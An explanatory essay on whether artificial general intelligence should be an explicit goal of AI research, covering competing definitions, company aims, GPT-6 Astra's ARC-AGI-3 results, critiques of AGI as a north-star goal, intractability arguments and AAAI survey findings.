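# Should artificial general intelligence be an explicit goal of AI research?

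## What does AGI mean, and who has made it their goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People disagree about the exact definition, but several of the largest technology companies have declared AGI their goal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote this goal into its charter in 2018. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, had been working towards it since 2010. In 2025 Meta and Microsoft each set up a research group with "superintelligence" in its name. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

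Many academics object to the aim. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up AGI as its north-star goal, the single overarching aim that guides its work. Other critics think the goal is coherent but that nobody should pursue it, because the resulting systems would be too dangerous.

Public debate about AGI tends to merge three questions: whether AGI is a definite target, whether aiming at it makes for good research, and whether achieving it would be good. Answering one settles little about the others. Someone who thinks AGI is well defined, for example, may still want governments to ban it. Still, it is hard to judge either the research programme or the danger without some idea of what would count as achieving AGI.

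### History of the term

The goal of human-level AI is older than the term "AGI". In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. Adding "general" would have been redundant, because human-level ability was already the goal. Over the following decades most of the field turned to narrower problems, such as playing chess or encoding the rules that medical specialists use in diagnosis, so those who still wanted to build human-level AI needed a new term for it.

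Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. Almost no one noticed the term then. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a collection of essays. The book came out in 2007 and a small annual conference began the next year, but mainstream researchers mostly kept their distance. Legg went on to found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI was founded in 2015, and within a few years AGI had become a goal of the industry.

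Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. That seems right, though its early users didn't share a single meaning. Gubrud focused on replacing people in operations. Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007 that does not mention people. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones.

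Much of the ambiguity in "AGI" comes from the word "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect eight senses of the word from the machine-learning literature. A system may be general because it performs many tasks that its designers chose in advance, or because they could train it to do any task. It may handle many kinds of data, or cope with problems unlike anything in its training. A system could easily have one of these properties without the others.

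### Competing definitions

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This usefully ties the idea to something people already measure and pay for. But it leaves open whether manual labour counts, which humans the system must outperform, how much supervision it may have, and whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. The standard also changes over time, because the price of a task tends to fall when software takes it over. A list of valuable work drawn up afterwards will therefore be weighted towards whatever machines still do badly.

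Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI needed a firmer definition of AGI, because for years it had a clause that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) follows the clause through its versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that under a 2023 agreement AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition did not include intelligence, and it put AGI well into the future, since OpenAI was then losing money and, as The Decoder noted, expected no annual profit before 2029. In October 2025 the two companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

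None of this appears to apply any longer. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms. Its revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though no longer exclusively. Willison concluded that the clause was gone. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters in September that the term AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

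*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with a scale. It rates a system on both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most of them. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates autonomy separately, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. It classes the chatbots of 2023 as already Emerging AGI, so on this scale, asking whether a system is AGI means little unless one specifies a level.

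François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems), cares more about learning than about accumulated skill. In 2024 he proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, defines AGI similarly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that had memorised every profession's textbooks would not meet this definition if it needed a million examples to learn a new card game.

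*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, the paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which abilities vary together. The paper adapts human tests for each ability and gives each 10% of the total score, with 100% counting as AGI.

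GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's scores were very uneven. It earned the full ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and six for hearing. It earned four each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, and three for speed. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain the result. Because each of the ten abilities has equal weight, a system that scores zero on this one cannot score above 90% overall.

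*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definitions, counts it as a strength of this kind that psychological theory fixes the ten domains beforehand, so nobody can trim the list to suit a particular system. The paper also notes that the definition requires a system to cover many domains but not to transfer skill to novel conditions. The definition does not cover independent action, or settle whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and their score does not directly predict which jobs a system could automate. The same machine could therefore count as AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under the ten-domain test, or the reverse, even if both were applied correctly.

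### One model against the definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said that the model likely marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra |
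|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Undecided |
| $100 billion in profits | No longer in force |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Meets "Emerging"; "Competent" undecided |
| Chollet: no task left that is easy for people and hard for AI | Fails in the standard test setup; undecided with OpenAI's adapter |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten abilities | Undecided; their published scores stop at GPT-5 |

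The evidence on Chollet's test depends on what counts as the model. ARC-AGI-3, the current benchmark in the series, contains 135 abstract game-like environments. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the environments. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the leading models scored under 1%.

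ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less ($18,817 against $26,098), and in it Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

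Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around the model. This is probably too strong, because neither of the adapter's functions, as ARC Prize describes them, gives Astra any information about the games. They let it keep using its own earlier thinking. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% without the adapter and 98.4% with it. The higher score is the better guide to what the whole product can do, but there is good reason to prefer the lower one when comparing models from different companies, since they are all tested with the same setup.

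The gap persists with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. It scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it too needed the special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

Even a perfect score would not show that a system meets Chollet's condition, which covers every task that people find easy, because a benchmark samples only a few. ARC Prize says that its series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it has released harder versions as models improved on earlier ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, similarly calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He also predicts that the model will do best where answers are easy to verify and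 will struggle with open-ended work in the real world.

There is little published evidence on whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The company reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. But EconoTimes (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, points out that the launch announcement gave no result for GDPval, an evaluation of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval was the test closest to the charter's wording, but even a high score would not have shown that Astra was "highly autonomous", since doing a task well on request requires much less than holding down the job.

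The adapter's success does not show that Astra has the lasting memory that GPT-5 lacked on the ten-ability test. Preserving its reasoning during a game is closer to working memory. Long-term storage, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, would require the model to learn something from the game and retain it afterward. They chose to test abilities separately partly because a system can pass broader tasks by using a strength to make up for a weakness, and the preserved reasoning may be an example of this.

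### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI has kept AGI in its mission but become less definite about what the term means. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. By August he was calling it "not a super useful term". At the Astra briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring success, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, who quotes these remarks from a report by Frederic Lardinois, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI announced an AGI era only after doing so no longer had contractual consequences. Brockman may instead believe that the era has begun but see no way to prove it.

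Google DeepMind's founders set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, but people at the company set very different bars for AGI. Hassabis, who still leads it, reserves the word for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, a test almost no human would pass. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, a standard most people would meet. A forecast of AGI from Google DeepMind is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

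Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that the term is imprecise and has too many science fiction associations, and proposed "powerful AI" instead. His description is more specific than most definitions of AGI and in some ways more demanding than OpenAI's. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, would work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies at once, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic says its mission is to make the world's transition through such AI safe, but it trains frontier models in competition with OpenAI and Google, so it is building the same kind of system under another name.

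Leaders at Meta disagreed openly about AGI. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, rejected the term, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised, and preferred "human-level AI" or "advanced machine intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced in January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence, and in mid-2025 he created Meta Superintelligence Labs. His stated aim became "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals, rather than a central system that automates valuable work. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to start a company.

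Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that companies declaring their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and offered economic growth of 10% a year as a better sign that AI had changed the world. That November Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". By this he meant very capable systems that stay within set limits and serve people, often in a single domain such as medicine. He explicitly excluded unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy. The October 2025 agreement with OpenAI had just freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was building its own frontier models in competition with its partner OpenAI.

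### From AGI to superintelligence

The declared aim has thus shifted from AGI to superintelligence. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and Meta and Microsoft adopted the word within the year. One plausible reason is that models had begun to meet some definitions of AGI, and a company cannot easily recruit staff and raise money for a goal that its own president thinks it has reached.

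Like AGI, superintelligence is hard to define. Saying that a system "greatly exceeds human ability" requires a scale for measuring the difference. Companies also use the word for quite different things, including Zuckerberg's assistant, Suleyman's bounded medical system and OpenAI's successor to AGI. Computers have outperformed the best humans in narrow fields for decades without anyone calling the result superintelligence in the full sense, so breadth matters here as much as it did for AGI.

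The measurement now has a practical use. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A "gray, fuzzy" definition can be enough for a mission, but a limit that competing companies have to observe and outsiders have to check needs a number or a test that all of them accept.

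## Does AGI make a good goal for a research field?

Researchers can work with a vaguer goal than regulators can. Physicists have looked for a quantum theory of gravity for decades without knowing what form it will take, and nobody considers that a reason to stop, so vagueness alone doesn't rule out AGI as a research goal. AGI is a good goal if people who aim at it do better research than they otherwise would.

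### The case for a shared aim

Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the early AGI movement as a reaction to projects such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Early AGI researchers wanted to study intelligence "as a whole in a domain independent way", a phrase that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) quotes in *Science*. Researchers with this aim have a reason to work on abilities that no single application requires, and to ask whether separate advances in vision, language and planning can be combined.

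Some people who favour a different approach still find the idea of AGI useful. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) recommends many specialised systems working together, but keeps AGI as a "useful reference point" for how broad they should be collectively. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls AGI a well-established and rigorous field of research, and blames hype for its reputation.

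The best-known historical argument for generality comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human expertise into their programs, which eventually lost to simpler methods that improved as computers got faster. Large language models fit this pattern, since a single model trained to predict text now outperforms many systems built only for translation or summarising. But Sutton's lesson concerns general methods, which can produce narrow systems, so a researcher could follow it without aiming at AGI. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used one method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but each trained version could play only one of them.

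Advocates answer the charge of vagueness with more precise definitions, such as Google DeepMind's levels or the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues. A precise definition at least gives critics something specific to correct. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the ten-ability score is an average, so a very high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. OpenAI's charter defines AGI without a score, so this objection could not be made to it.

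A field may not need a shared ultimate aim to make progress. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) lists works that changed the direction of machine learning. Sutton's essay is on the list, but most of the works gave other researchers something to build on or test. AlexNet (2012), which turned computer vision towards deep learning, classified images. The Transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, improved the processing of sequences such as sentences. Yang and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the list shows only that large changes have happened without everyone sharing an ambitious aim, not that such aims are useless.

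### The six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the fullest case against AGI as a north-star goal. Their position paper, written by sixteen people from universities, companies and research institutes, appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe six obstacles to choosing good goals, which they call "traps", and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they share a word and assume they share a goal. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, takes an example from a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They first described AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person could do at a computer, only better. They then lowered the standard to "extraordinarily capable" systems, raised it again, and ended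 with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio, one of the paper's sixteen authors, remarks that calculators would qualify. The paper has no objection to open disagreement, such as scholars' disputes over what "privacy" and "fairness" mean.

*Supercharging bad science* results from the same vagueness. Without knowing what would count as success, researchers can't design an experiment that might fail, and their measurements may lack external validity, meaning that the scores don't correspond to the real-world ability in question. The paper criticises a 2022 study that presented a model's skill at linking objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination". A related mistake is to treat an engineering success as confirmation of a theory, which Salvaggio compares to concluding that bridges understand gravity because a bridge bears weight.

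Researchers fall into the trap of *presuming value-neutrality* when they treat intelligence as a purely technical matter. Defining intelligence, like defining health, requires deciding which abilities are desirable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's measure, "universal intelligence", which gives more weight to success in simpler environments. No theorem shows that such success is more worth having.

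In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. Sara Hooker argued in 2021 that deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to parallel processing happened to be available. The race for top benchmark scores is a current example, since high scores bring money and reputation even when test questions have leaked into the training data. "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" expresses doubt that Chollet's ARC benchmarks avoid this problem, although Chollet wanted to widen the range of approaches that researchers try.

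*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. Developers take on generality debt when they rely on a system's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author (not Melanie Mitchell), gave Hendrix (2025) an example in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*. Developers train models on everything from newspapers to NSYNC fan fiction and call the mixture "general" without finding out what is in it. They then have little basis for predicting what the model will do.

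The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, concerns who chooses the goals. Salvaggio points out that labour unions have had little input on AGI, even though most of its proponents expect it to transform work. Other disciplines lose influence too, since developers who think a system already covers medicine may see no need to consult doctors. The cost of computing power excludes still more people, because even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies use.

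The authors recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. They also suggest spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI.

They also consider the reply that AGI is a good goal that needs better definitions. They credit *Levels of AGI* with separating disputes that earlier accounts had conflated, and say they "cannot rule out" work that reduces these problems while keeping AGI as the goal. They still reject the reply, partly because they think much of AGI's appeal is that it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with specificity and pluralism. They also think no definition will remove the term's cultural associations, so interested parties can keep attaching utopias and catastrophes to it. They would prefer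 "the support and benefit of human beings" if researchers do want one overarching goal.

### How much of this is AGI's fault?

Most of the traps would exist without AGI. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science would, and that the vagueness of AGI makes them much worse. Researchers competed for top scores in image recognition before AGI was a mainstream aim. One of the paper's own examples of exclusion is a narrow tool, image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Generality debt is the trap most closely connected to AGI, because people can only use generality as a reason to postpone decisions if they claim to have it or expect to get it.

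If the paper is claiming that pursuing AGI makes existing problems worse, it needs a comparison, but it offers examples instead. Researchers could match studies that present their results as progress towards AGI with similar studies that don't, and check which group more often states its hypothesis in advance or reports results that others can replicate. The difference might be small. Yang and colleagues audited 191 position papers submitted to two leading conferences in 2025, including this one, and found only one that explicitly said what observation would undermine its position. Position papers aren't experiments, but researchers evidently leave claims untestable in many areas besides AGI.

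The argument about hype is stronger, and events since have supported it. In March 2025 Margaret Mitchell predicted that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved because of the money already spent on it. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced the likely onset of AGI. Still, this is mainly an argument against the word "AGI". Anthropic already does without the term, and a field that dropped it could carry on with the same research.

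The fallback goal of benefiting human beings is also vague, because it doesn't specify which people should benefit, by how much, or what to do when one group gains at another's expense. It also fails to distinguish the authors' position from their opponents', since OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its defence, the goal is openly about values, and researchers have established ways to test whether a product meets the needs of particular patients or users. It seems better suited to choosing among specific goals than to serving as one. Margaret Mitchell gives policymakers more usable advice, which is to ask what a technology should be useful for and what its makers would have to do to demonstrate that usefulness.

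The paper's objection is also narrower than its title may suggest. In a pluralist field, some people could work on AGI, as long as the rest didn't have to justify their work as a contribution to it.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper. The closest thing is a rival proposal, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun (2026). They agree that the field should drop AGI as its goal. In their view, people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but he looks good only beside other humans, since a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write. They would instead aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast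 a system adapts to new tasks.

Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, so the dispute is largely about what "general" means.

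One problem with the proposal is that someone has to decide which tasks are "important", which is the sort of value judgement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to make openly. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. They infer that a system with finite energy does better to concentrate on a few tasks. That would follow if learning each new task took resources from the others without helping with them, but the tasks people care about share a lot of structure, and learning one often helps with the next.

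### Ideology and adoption

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to where the goal came from. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024) they group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements hope to transform humanity through technology or to safeguard its distant future. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their adherents started and funded the race to AGI, in pursuit of a utopia that most people had no part in choosing.

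The companies' early history does show this influence. DeepMind's founders, for instance, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI. But James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, responding in 2023 to earlier statements of the argument, objected that the label groups together people with very different politics. It also covers many of the people who most want to stop AGI. And a goal's origins, however unpleasant, don't determine whether it leads to good research today.

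Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise it, engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system advertised as able to act in any environment has no such conditions. Developers can reply that they test general-purpose computers one use at a time. That approach covers only the uses they think of, which is a reason to limit what they promise about the others.

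Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread about as gradually. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around them. If AI follows the same course, its effects will depend on how organisations adopt it, and reaching AGI in a laboratory will not be much of a turning point. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that people are already adopting AI unusually quickly, and that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress.

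Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about adoption, but that would not count against AGI as a scientific aim, since scientists often pursue results with no immediate economic effect. Their argument is stronger against the claim that AGI deserves most of a field's money because it will solve society's other problems.

### Could the goal be unattainable?

Some cognitive scientists doubt that AGI refers to anything definite that researchers could achieve. Mitchell writes in *Science* that most cognitive scientists would deny that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale that engineers can increase. They see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suits a particular way of life and depends on having a body and living among other people. She also notes that scholars once wrongly expected chess, translation and conversation to require general human-level intelligence.

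Xu (2024) wrote *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"* as a doctoral student in the older AGI tradition. Xu accepts that the field lacks a rigorous definition, but says that "general" has always meant, at its core, that a system is not restricted to one domain. On this view, a system can rely on a body and still be general, because its knowledge may come from its particular experience while its learning mechanism remains general. This is a fair answer to the point about bodies, but Mitchell's point about scales still counts against reducing AGI to a single score and against forecasts that treat intelligence as a single rising quantity.

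Other critics go further and claim a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that building human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning the resources required grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in a given situation, a random pick would succeed 5% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin that may shrink, though not too fast, as descriptions of situations get longer. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

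The proof shows that a fast way of doing this would solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Ingenia's method would make this easy, because one could run it on some of the data and test whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh examples. Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fast solution can exist, so Ingenia's method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" of human cognition.

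*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The proof requires a learning method to work on any data a computer could efficiently generate, including data that looks nothing like human behaviour. But human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. If the proof were valid, replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, would prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The same kind of substitution would rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

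This objection seems decisive against the claim as stated. The theorem shows that no method can learn everything, but it does not show that no method can learn what people do. Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI is achievable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. At the opposite extreme, Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that today's systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

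### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026).

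These results don't refute the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, but they undermine the conclusions drawn from it. A correct proof produced by an AI system is a real proof, not a decoy. The paper also treats "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly interchangeable, but a system can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years whether or not it thinks or behaves like a mathematician. Most definitions of AGI require only the performance. The results also illustrate Guerzhoy's point about worst cases. Finding proofs of limited length is intractable in general, yet AI systems have found important ones.

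Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of breadth. Mathematics suits current AI unusually well because a computer can check an answer regardless of how it was reached. Few teachers, managers or nurses can have their work checked so clearly. In *Why AI is harder than we think*, Melanie Mitchell had already warned against treating an advance in narrow AI as a first step towards general intelligence. The warning applies less well to Claude than to Deep Blue, since Claude also writes software and converses, but success in mathematics is still no substitute for evidence about other kinds of work.

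Even within mathematics, AI's record is uneven. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten. Levent Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

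Both sides can claim some support here. Claude is a general-purpose model, as we would expect from Sutton's lesson, and not the specialised system that Goldfeder and colleagues would recommend. But the problem it solved was very specific, with a precise statement and a test of success that everyone accepted in advance.

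## What do AI researchers and the public want?

Most AI researchers have never published an opinion on whether AGI should be a goal of their research, and those who write position papers about it may not be typical of the field. Surveys reach many more people, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded and who chooses to reply.

### The AAAI panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, led a large study of where AI research is going while she was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. The society published the results in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Rossi chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics. Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig and Besmira Nushi, who were not among the 24, also contributed to the AGI chapter.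 Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Norvig had argued in a 2023 essay with Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI had already arrived in its most important respects.

The panel found that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought that AI systems in early 2025 planned poorly over long periods, couldn't learn continuously, and had no structured memory of particular events. It also thought they were weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world.

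Rossi's panel also surveyed the society's community and received 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents (67%) worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Four results concern AGI directly:

- 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.
- 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. (Scaling means using more computing power, more data and larger models.)
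- 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place.
- 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned.

The last of these is the most radical, since governments can regulate a technology without owning it. The Decoder reports it as support for public control, which could mean much less than ownership.

### Do researchers reject AGI?

Some journalists reported the survey as a verdict against pursuing AGI, under the headlines *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* (Gizmodo) and *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (Live Science). Both headlines rely on the 76% figure, but for that question respondents were asked whether scaling would work, not whether AGI is worth having. Someone who expects scaling to fail may still be pursuing AGI by another method.

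The 77% figure is also easy to misread. TechSpot reported that only 23% of researchers "are focused on" pursuing AGI, but the question was about priorities, not what people work on. The question's two options aren't really alternatives either, because a company could pursue AGI and still insist on an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

The panel's questions about reasoning let people endorse both general and specialised aims, and most did. Of those who answered, 47% called it essential for research to focus on human-level reasoning and another 42% called it valuable. For reasoning in specific domains, 43% said essential and 50% said valuable. These researchers evidently want AI to reach human level in at least one important respect, reasoning, and don't think this has to come at the expense of narrower work.

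The opposition to a halt is the clearest sign that respondents hadn't turned against AGI research, but it doesn't show that they wanted AGI soon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2025 survey by Severin Field that asked participants when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers, from never to as fast as possible. One was "Eventually, but not soon". AAAI's questions about priorities and a halt couldn't identify respondents who held this view. The AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety states that building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. Many of the 70% could agree with that and still think that research should continue.

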